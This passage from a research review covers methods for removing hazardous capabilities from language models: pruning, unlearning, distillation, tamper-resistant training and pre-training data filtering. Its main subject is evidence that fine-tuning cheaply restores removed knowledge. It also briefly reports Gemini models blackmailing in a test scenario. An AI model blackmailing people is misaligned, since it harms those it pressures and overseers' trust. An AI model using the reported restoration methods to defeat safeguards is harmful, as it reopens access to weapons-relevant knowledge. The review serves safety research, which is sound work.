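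These results seem to conflict with the finding that some abilities depend on a few critical heads or neurons. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) pruned Qwen models that specialise in maths or code, ranking neurons by how much more active they were on the target task than on dialogue and reading comprehension. Deleting the least specific neurons always harmed the target task less than deleting random ones. Deleting the most specific 10% completely destroyed performance on the target task, while performance on the other tasks stayed fairly stable.

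But Siam and colleagues compared targeted with random pruning before any further training, and Michaud and colleagues also found that targeting helped at that stage. In their experiments, the advantage disappeared only after further training. Siam and colleagues' models could also adapt after pruning. Deleting the 35% least specific neurons lowered the larger maths model's score from 94.5% to 57.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 73.8%.

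A few neurons can therefore be critical to a model before further training, even though that training can replace them. Randomly pruning half the neurons presumably removes about half of the critical ones, and the model then has to compensate. Siam and colleagues' fine-tuning results cover only models that kept their most specific neurons, so they don't show how quickly a model would recover from losing those neurons.

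The size of the pruned pieces may matter too. According to *Small LLMs* (2026), the benefit of starting from a trained model comes mainly from the shape of the remaining network when pruning removes large pieces, but depends more on which weights survive when it removes small ones. Random pruning might therefore compare less well with a method that chooses individual weights.

### Overlap in the subject itself

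Even a perfectly organised model would have trouble separating subjects that share content. In the Wikipedia experiment, unlearning biology damaged medicine, chemistry and earth science more than it damaged distant subjects, partly because the unlearning methods included protective training on examples of the distant subjects but not the neighbouring ones. The less entangled models also lost less in the neighbouring subjects with two of the three methods, but the result for the third was unclear.

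Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out how such damage spreads in a simple case. In linear regression, suppose a developer makes a model forget one example, x_f, by training it to get that example wrong. The extra loss on another example, x_q, is then approximately

extra loss ≈ c × (x_q · x_f)²

where c is the same for every x_q. If the examples are vectors of length 1, one with a similarity of 0.8 to the forgotten example suffers 16 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.2. Their experiments with image classifiers followed the same pattern. After they made a network forget the handwritten digit 9, it lost the most accuracy on the digits it represented most similarly. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds this in language models too, and proposes practising the nearest retained examples more often during unlearning.

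Dolgova and Stich prove that, in a simplified model, training on all the retained examples can fully restore performance on those examples while leaving errors on similar ones that weren't in the training set. A developer who tested only on the retained examples would miss these errors.

Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data helps to separate the damage caused by the unlearning method from the damage caused by overlap between subjects. Suppose a model scores 70% in immunology, a copy trained without the virology texts scores 66%, and the original scores 58% after unlearning virology. The virology texts evidently taught the model some immunology, which accounts for four points of the twelve-point loss. The other eight come from the unlearning method, and a better method might avoid them.

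Those four points were lost with that particular forget set, and the developer could reduce the loss by removing fewer texts. But some of the facts are dual-use. Knowing how a virus enters a cell can help someone design a drug that blocks its entry, and it may also help someone make the virus more infectious. Any edit that deletes such a fact removes it for both purposes.

### Many circuits or one algorithm

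Michaud and colleagues ask whether a language model relies on many task-specific circuits or a single unified algorithm. A developer could in principle transfer task-specific circuits to a small specialist model, but if the model relies on a unified algorithm, the specialist would need all of it.

Several recent results support the view that different capabilities use separate circuits. Han and colleagues found that formal, social and physical reasoning use largely different neurons. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) found that small parts of two Llama models were enough to reproduce their behaviour on two language tasks, one of which was choosing the right pronoun. The two tasks needed circuits of different sizes. The larger model could generally lose at least as great a share of its components as the smaller one, so its extra size seemed to add redundancy.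 These tasks are very simple, though, and a small circuit for pronouns is weak evidence of how a model plans an experiment.

*Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) removed large parts of language models and found that what was left could still translate without further training, even in languages that the researchers had not used to decide what to keep. They infer that the models have a subnetwork for translation as a whole. They also think this subnetwork draws on representations that all languages share and that are spread throughout the model, so the pruned model still contains some of the general machinery.

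There is less direct evidence for a single algorithm. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent AI systems in any field tend to be general ones, as we'd expect if competence came from a common source. But this could also be because general systems receive most of the money and data. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models on formal derivations before ordinary language and reports that this helped them acquire other skills. This suggests that some of what a model learns from logic is useful elsewhere, but several reusable circuits could have the same effect as one algorithm.

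The evidence best fits a mixture in which many specialised circuits rely on a smaller number of shared ones. That would explain why researchers can break one ability while sparing others, and why thoroughly removing an ability usually does some damage elsewhere.

Which of the two accounts is right matters more for building a specialist model than for removing one capability from a general model. Even a model with a single reasoning algorithm would need facts and methods from virology to reason about viruses, and it could lose those while keeping the algorithm. But the better its general reasoning, the more virology it could work out again from the biology and chemistry it still knew.

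## Why do capabilities removed after training often return?

Post-hoc unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove a capability from a model that already has it. It takes far less compute than training a new model, but a small amount of fine-tuning usually brings the capability back. Most methods reward the model for outputs that no longer show the capability, and the outputs can change in this way while the underlying knowledge stays in the weights.

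### What unlearning methods change

Most methods train the model on two losses at once. One makes it worse on the forget set and the other protects the retain set. In gradient difference, the model trains normally on the retain set and in reverse on the forget set:

loss = −L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget and L_retain are ordinary prediction losses, and α sets the strength of the protection. With α = 0, the method is called gradient ascent. This objective is dangerous because prediction loss has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of the correct token from 1% to 0.01% raises the loss from 4.6 to 9.2, and lowering it to 0.0001% raises it to 13.8, so training can always improve the objective by lowering the probability further. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that the reversed gradient also disrupts unrelated knowledge. A popular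 variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), weakens the gradient once the forget-set text has become unlikely.

Maximum-entropy unlearning gives the model a definite target, which is to be completely unsure. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write it as

loss = KL(uniform, p_forget) + L_retain

Here p_forget is the model's prediction on forget-set text, and KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the loss pushes every token's probability towards 0.001%.

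Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal activations:

loss = ‖h(x_f) − c u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

The vector h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is its value before unlearning, and x_f and x_r are texts from the forget and retain sets. The first term pushes activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction u, scaled by c, so later layers receive noise. The second term keeps activations on retain-set text close to their original values. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that found much of RMU's effect comes from noise the model adds when it detects a harmful topic. Such a model still has the knowledge, and it must also recognise the topic to add the noise.

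The last family needs no forget loss. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to be better at the unwanted task, calculates how the weights changed, and moves the original weights the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − λ (θ_tuned − θ)

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, then λ = 1 gives a new weight of 0.44. The formula has no retain term, so the developer can protect other abilities only by choosing λ carefully. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) used this formula to make image models much worse at a chosen task with little loss on a general test. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), which applies these weight differences across image models, setting λ to 0.5 lowered the target task score by 23.0 points and two control scores by at most 1.7. Setting λ to 1 lowered the target score by 35.2 points and the control scores by 4.5 and 6.7.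 At higher values of λ, the target and control scores fell together.

### Hidden facts and deleted facts

Deeb and Roger's test fine-tunes a model on some of the removed facts and checks whether other, unrelated removed facts come back. This can uncover hidden facts without teaching them, because unlearning tends to give a model one general habit of failing on a type of question. Training the model to answer some of those questions can break the habit for the rest.

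The researchers applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, with settings that cost at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the untouched facts. For knowledge from pre-training, which included the dates of events and hazardous topics, the recovery rate was at least 88%. The ratio slightly overstates what came back, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or 83% of the original knowledge above chance. That is still most of it.

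In one experiment, Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of the model's knowledge of dates.

Two control experiments suggest that the test measures what it should. In the first, a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays was trained on some of them. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, so the training taught it almost nothing about them. In the second, the researchers built a model with hidden knowledge. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to stop giving some of them. Its accuracy on these fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on a subset of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

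Invented birthdays were also the only case where unlearning seemed to work. When the model had learned them through fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. Random guessing would give a rate of at least 25%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for virology learned in pre-training.

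A low recovery rate isn't proof of deletion, since a method might hide each fact in a different place.

### Why the right outputs are not enough

To study the removal of skills, Lee and colleagues compared a model trained to lose a skill with one that had never had it. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and a second, "clean" model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the clean model's predictions on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. No unlearning method that works through outputs could do better than this. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it much faster than the clean one learned it. They got the same result with a model trained to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

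A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same clean predictions, relearned Korean about as slowly as the clean model did. Two models can therefore give the same answers but differ greatly in how easily they regain a skill, depending on the weights they started from. Training makes whatever changes lower the loss, and suppressing an existing skill probably takes a smaller change than dismantling it.

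*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a model unlearned with NPO as sitting at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change to the weights is enough to undo the unlearning. This would help explain why even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can restore removed knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that problem but says the basic mechanism remains poorly understood.

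### Damage to neighbouring subjects

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The forget set covered the hazardous biology and cybersecurity in WMDP. They used the virology, college biology and computer security questions in MMLU to represent nearby knowledge that the model should keep. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that the model lost.

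| Method | Hazardous questions | Nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| RMU with an adaptive noise scale | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% |
| Gradient difference | 55.1% | 59.0% |

A loss of about 55% on the hazardous questions, or 59% in the nearby subjects, would reduce the model to guessing. Measured against those limits, RMU removed nearly nine-tenths of the hazardous knowledge and almost half of the nearby knowledge. It left perplexity on general text unchanged, so a developer who checked only general text would have missed the loss in nearby subjects. Gradient ascent and gradient difference ruined the model, multiplying its perplexity on general text by roughly 1,000 and 100, respectively.

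In a later relearning test, the RMU model's score on the hazardous questions rose by 27 points, about as much as it had lost. The badly damaged models gained about one point at most. Gradient ascent had destroyed most of its model's abilities, so this test alone would misleadingly rank it as the most durable method.

These figures depend on the model and the settings. RMU hardly changed Qwen3-32B, for example, and Deeb and Roger found settings for gradient difference that kept most of the model's general ability.

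In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They divided Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 small forget sets from them, and unlearned each set separately. After gradient ascent, a Llama model's accuracy fell by 9.3 points on questions about the forgotten passages, 3.6 points on other passages from the same topic and nearly as much, 2.9 points, on other topics. NPO did less damage outside the forget set, but it also raised the loss on the forget set much less. They could partly predict the damage from features such as the similarity between the forget set and the text to be kept, so a developer could reject a risky forget set before unlearning it.

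### Copying the model without the hidden skill

Lee and colleagues' third model suggests a remedy called distillation, in which a student model with random initial weights learns only from the outputs of an unlearned teacher. The student should learn the abilities those outputs show but not the ones the teacher retains but does not show. In their experiments, the distilled students relearned the removed skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained without the forget data.

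Distilling into random weights costs almost as much as training again, so they also tried resetting the unlearned model only partly:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

N is random noise and β sets its scale. At α = 0 the student starts as the unlearned model itself, and at α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α made the removal more durable, but the repair took longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing power that retraining needs. Developers would also need to label only about 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires them to check all of it.

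Distillation passes the teacher's faults on to the student. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher produced with RMU got 62% of addition and subtraction problems right, compared with 80% for the one produced with maximum entropy, and distillation worked less well with the RMU teacher.

The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a partial reset to Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-weight model from Google. This made the removal more durable but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A developer with more data and computing power might do better, but 60–80% of the cost of training a leading model is a lot of money. The method makes most sense for a company that already plans to distil a large model into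 a smaller, cheaper one, because removing the capability first adds little to the cost.

### Training a model to resist

Tamper-resistant training tries to make the removal hold even when someone changes the weights. One version looks for weights at which the model stays ignorant after the worst small change δ:

minimise over θ: [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) ] + α L_retain(θ)

F, the forget part of an unlearning loss, is low when the model fails on the forget set, and ρ limits the size of the change. Other methods simulate fine-tuning attacks during training or add noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text.

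The defences have mostly performed worse in other researchers' tests than in their developers' own. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that fine-tuning has consistently undone standard unlearning within dozens of steps. Developers often report that their tamper-resistant methods withstand thousands of training examples or more, but the best result Casper and colleagues know of from outside testing is several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The threat is greatest for models whose weights anyone can download, since a company that keeps its weights private can refuse to fine-tune them on material that would restore the capability.

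*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) reports one of the strongest results so far. It used a version of NPO that updates each weight matrix as a whole, and the resulting model stayed close to a model trained only on the retained data throughout a relearning test. The test measured how easily the model could complete particular answers after seeing a small part of the forget set again, which is narrower than testing whether it could regain expertise in a subject.

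Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, started during pre-training instead of afterwards. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered the most medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then counted how much medical text each finished model needed before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything:

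| Model with about one billion weights | Medical text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering only | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the requirement by 20, compared with about 1.5 for RMU. In the smallest model, with 113 million weights, suppression only tripled the requirement, so its advantage grew with model size. Spillover was modest. The loss on correct answers rose by 4.09 for medical questions, 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for general subjects, and filtering alone had already raised the biology loss by 0.44.

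Still, 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of 15 to 20 books, and only about 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. Glarou and Jaggi haven't shown that the trend continues in much larger models or holds for hazardous subjects. The best available method therefore considerably increases the amount of data needed for recovery, but from a very low starting point, and no method yet makes that amount large in absolute terms.

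Even complete deletion might not stop a capability from returning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can contain no information about the removed material and still learn it very quickly. The speed depends on how the weights respond to training as well as on what they store. Deeb and Roger's test can reveal that knowledge is still present, but even a perfect result wouldn't show how long it would take to restore deleted knowledge.

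### Harmful abilities from harmless knowledge

Barez and colleagues raise a different objection in their survey of unlearning. Even if a method permanently deleted every dangerous fact, the model might rebuild the removed capability by combining many pieces of knowledge that are each harmless alone. For example, a model that has lost its knowledge of how to exploit security flaws might work out an exploit from its remaining knowledge of programming. Such an ability doesn't come from any particular training document, so it is hard to say what the forget set should contain.

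Deleting more of the underlying knowledge would make a capability harder to rebuild, but it would also remove useful abilities. It could weaken other safeguards too. For example, a model without knowledge of security flaws may fail to detect one in the code it is writing. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning is better suited to removing specific data, such as private records, than to controlling capabilities, and that it can only be one safeguard among several.

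Their argument is mainly conceptual, and they don't measure how often models rebuild removed abilities. The importance of rebuilding probably varies by subject. Reasoning can't replace arbitrary experimental results in virology, but finding a flaw in a program depends much more on general principles, so unlearning should do less to prevent it. A developer can test for rebuilding by giving the unlearned model problems it could solve only by combining facts it was allowed to keep. Most unlearning benchmarks consist of separate multiple-choice questions, which are a poor test of this.

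## Does leaving data out of pre-training spare general reasoning?

Data filtering leaves the unwanted material out of pre-training so that the model never learns the capability. In the published experiments, filtered models do worse than unfiltered ones on the removed subject and about as well on general tests. Restoring the capability usually takes more fine-tuning than it does after unlearning, though the computing can still cost less than a hundred dollars. A filtered model can also use the missing knowledge if someone puts it in the prompt.

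Ruis and colleagues found that models learn procedures from many different documents, which gives some reason to expect a model that never reads about virology to still learn general reasoning from the rest of its training data. Neighbouring subjects are more at risk, because a filter that drops virology papers also drops whatever immunology they contain.

### How a filter chooses what to remove

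A pre-training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for experts to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) sorted the documents in two stages. The first was a text search for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 91% of the total, went straight into the training data.

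A classifier then scored each remaining document from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be hazardous, and the filter dropped every document above a chosen threshold. The classifier was a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

Two fractions describe the errors a filter makes:

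precision = hazardous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

recall = hazardous documents removed ÷ all hazardous documents

Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more useful text, so recall rises and precision usually falls. On a test set of labelled documents, the keyword list alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision on ordinary web text was probably much lower. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier confirmed only about one in nine of the documents the keywords had flagged. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105 for most of their two-stage filters because they preferred losing harmless biology to missing hazardous biology.

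### What the filtered models could still do

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models repeated a small part of their reduced datasets so that they trained on as much text as the unfiltered one. The hazard questions came from WMDP. Many of its questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest option scores 46%. The researchers removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they left the options out of the prompt and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

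| Test | Unfiltered | Keywords only | Keywords and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 51.8% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.4% |

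The filtered models did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown, perhaps because they could still rule out implausible answers. Some general scores rose and others fell, mostly by less than two points.

These results show that filtering didn't do broad damage, but they are weaker evidence about its effect on reasoning. The four general tests mostly measure knowledge, common sense and reading, and even the unfiltered model got fewer than half of the MMLU questions right. We can't tell from a model this weak whether filtering would harm the long chains of inference that today's leading models can carry out.

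In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one with filtered data and one with unfiltered data. At their chosen filtering threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions, which test hazardous knowledge, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Scores on prose, code, maths, general knowledge and harmless chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model had fairly little hazardous knowledge, and filtering removed only a third of it, measured by accuracy above chance, so this is a much weaker removal than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

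Chen and colleagues also tried six ways of spotting harmful text. Having Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document against written instructions worked best on artificial test documents. But when they added this check to their ordinary classifier, the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly. They suspect the artificial documents differ too much from real web pages. A classifier's test score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will filter, and developers can only find out by training a model.

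### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models hadn't learned the subject, but they did well when given the abstract. This is the study's most direct evidence that filtering spares in-context learning, even within the removed subject. However, the questions were deliberately trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so they test reading more than reasoning.

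The same result makes filtering less effective at preventing misuse, because a model with a search tool can look up what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could look it up too, so the model adds little. That seems right for single facts, but less so for an agent that reads a hundred papers and works out how they fit together.

They also combined filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. The combined models resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But every defence failed when they fine-tuned the model on hazardous papers and also supplied the abstract.

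Because a filtered model can still learn from its prompt, a company that keeps its weights private could train one such model and give approved scientists access to a database of the missing material, which the model would read when needed.

### Filtering single tokens

Hazardous text often appears in short passages of otherwise harmless documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep such a passage or discard the harmless text around it. For example, if 20 tokens of a 1,000-token article about indoor farming discuss the bacteria that cause food poisoning, filtering them out also removes the other 980.

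Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed only the unwanted tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. In the simplest version, the model reads the whole document but gets no training on predicting the medical tokens:

loss = sum over tokens of mₜ × (−log pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability the model gives to the correct token t, and mₜ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. In a stricter version, called removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model can't use it as context.

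This method needs a label for every token. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of text using a tool that breaks a larger model's activations into interpretable features, about 600 of which concerned medicine. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. It uses the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can mean an infection or malicious software.

In models with 521 million weights, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering did for the same loss on medical text, so it removed as much medical capability while harming the neighbouring subject less. At 1.8 billion weights, the largest size trained, a developer using unfiltered data could match the token-removal model's medical loss with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

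The gap between 7,000 and 30 probably exaggerates token filtering's advantage, because token filtering prevents practice at predicting medical words, which is what the loss on medical text measures. On two sets of medical exam questions, both kinds of filter brought the largest models down to around the level of guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other science or the humanities. The filtered models also confidently made false claims about medicine, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

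Removing medical tokens from pre-training data didn't stop a model from learning to refuse health questions. After refusal training, it refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. A model whose data was filtered by document instead of by token refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think token removal makes it easy for a model to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. That wouldn't help it distinguish between two removed subjects, such as neurology and infectious disease.

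When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the labelling error rate made the filter much less effective. They could partly compensate by lowering the threshold and training a larger model, which learned enough about other subjects from the remaining text. But aggressive filtering still raised the loss on those subjects.

### How long the removal lasts

O'Brien and colleagues tested durability by fine-tuning their filtered models on two passes through 24,453 hazardous biology papers, which took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models improved, but O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that they stayed well below the unfiltered model. The other safeguards in the study failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, did nothing to restore the filtered models' hazardous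 knowledge.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), working with the UK government's AI Security Institute, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to predict hidden amino acids much as ordinary language models predict words. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Their widest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, for a total of 4.8% of the sequences.

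Filtering worked better as the models grew, because unfiltered models improve much more at the removed subject than filtered models do. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers scored them by rank correlation with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. Rathi and Radford and Roland and colleagues found the same trend in language models.

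The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. In the 3-billion-weight model, most of the loss in predicting mutations came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, the correlation fell by only 0.018. So the filter worked well on average but barely affected some of the viruses a developer would worry about most.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed. Models of every size matched their unfiltered counterparts at predicting viral proteins within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pre-training. The computing cost rose with model size, to $47–79 for the largest. Fine-tuning slightly worsened predictions for other proteins.

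One study therefore presents filtering as the most durable safeguard available, and the other says it is not durable. Much of the disagreement comes from the standard of comparison. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards, which are very fragile, while Maiwald and colleagues asked whether an attacker could afford to reverse it. We can put both on the same scale with the usual estimate of computing cost:

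operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For the language model, this gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 13 billion billion operations. The largest protein model needed 14 to 24 billion billion to recover fully, so the attack on the language model used slightly less compute. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this attack would cost about $50 and treat that as the price of reversing the filter, though by O'Brien's account the attack didn't fully reverse it.

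The training material also differed. The protein researchers fine-tuned on the sequences that the filter had removed, and most such data is public. The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 35 million documents, most of them harmless, and the attack used fewer than 25,000. Collecting a good set of hazardous texts may be the expensive part, since someone who already had them would pay little for the computing. The WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to assemble, according to figures O'Brien and colleagues cite, and truly dangerous material would be harder to find.

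The tests also measured different things. The protein models were trained and tested on predicting viral sequences, whereas the language models were trained on papers and tested on exam questions that require knowledge of particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered language model, tested on its prediction of medical text, caught up after only 0.10 million tokens. This suggests that prediction loss recovers sooner than factual knowledge, though their filter may also have left more medical text in the data.

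How much harder filtering is to reverse than unlearning depends on what is filtered. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as reversing the unlearning method RMU, whereas reversing token removal took 13 times as many. A developer who needs the removal to last would therefore gain more from removing tokens than from removing documents, at least for models of this size.

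### Removing knowledge and removing behaviour

Filtering works less well on a model's tendencies than on its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that models learn precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, from a small set of documents, while rudeness or compliance with harmful requests requires no such knowledge and can develop from almost any text.

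In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* described the same problem in fine-tuning. The researchers studied three unwanted behaviours of Gemini models: refusing to believe that the year was 2026, resorting to blackmail in an artificial test scenario, and expressing negative emotions when a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong. They fine-tuned a pre-trained Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with answers written either by another Gemini model or by other developers' models. The date confusion and the blackmail appeared when Gemini had written the answers and mostly disappeared when other developers' models had. The negative emotions hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

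The researchers then looked for the prompts behind the date confusion and the blackmail. The date confusion seemed to come from 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini answers to those prompts with answers from the other models removed the confusion, but dropping the prompts altogether had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing the Gemini answers to 540 prompts that involved role-play removed the blackmail, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect.

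The researchers aren't sure why. The remaining answers may contain mild versions of the behaviour that a filter can't detect, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it should be and add the missing behaviour itself. In either case, removing the bad examples doesn't give the model good ones to learn from. By contrast, a model that never reads a particular fact, such as a measurement, usually has no other way to learn it.

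Pre-training text can still shape behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pre-training text about AI affects how well a model behaves, and that later training weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of new research, adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI late in pre-training reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Adding good examples seems to improve a model's dispositions more than deleting bad ones does.

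### What a filtered model can work out

Barez and colleagues objected that a model might use harmless knowledge to rebuild a capability that unlearning had removed. The same objection applies to filtering. A reader replying to O'Brien added that the model would rebuild the capability with the same reasoning that makes it useful elsewhere, so nobody could remove the capability without also removing that reasoning.

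The protein study gives a small example of this problem. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap between its predictions for viral proteins and those of the unfiltered model, and 33% on a separate set of viral measurements. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* similarly found that a simple classifier could read signs of dual-use knowledge from the activations of filtered biological models.

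Other evidence points the opposite way. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models did worse on those families and mostly no worse on others. Evidently the models couldn't learn much about a missing family from related ones. But these models are tiny and don't reason in words, whereas the objection concerns models that can spend hours on a problem. None of these experiments tested such a model.

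### Filtering in practice

Filtering also requires a developer to choose which subjects a model will lack before training it. Offering customers every combination of n subjects would take 2ⁿ separately trained models, or 32 for five subjects. It would take less training to build one filtered model and then teach copies of it the missing subjects for approved users. Rathi and Radford think this would be reasonably efficient for a developer, but each combination would still need extra training and a separate model, which detachable modules are meant to avoid.

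Many developers already filter to some extent. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for the open-weight model it released that year. Maiwald and colleagues list Llama 3 and Gemma 3 among the models with filtered data. Two leading biological models were also trained on filtered data: Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, and ESM3-open without a large set of viral proteins. But in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a summary of the study it led, the research group EleutherAI complained that no company had described its filtering methods, how much it removed or what effect this had. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much a company's filter contributes to the safety of its models.

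Anthropic has decided to rely on classifiers that screen conversations, rather than on filtering, to prevent the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It found that removing only the most directly relevant text had small effects. Removing enough to make a model truly unhelpful for such weapons would probably have taken out a very broad range of chemistry and biology, making the model much less useful for legitimate science. A company that runs its own models can use classifiers, but people who download a model's weights can leave the classifier out. Filtering therefore matters most for open-weight models, because everyone has access to whatever the model has learned.

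## Can training confine a capability to a part that can be switched off?

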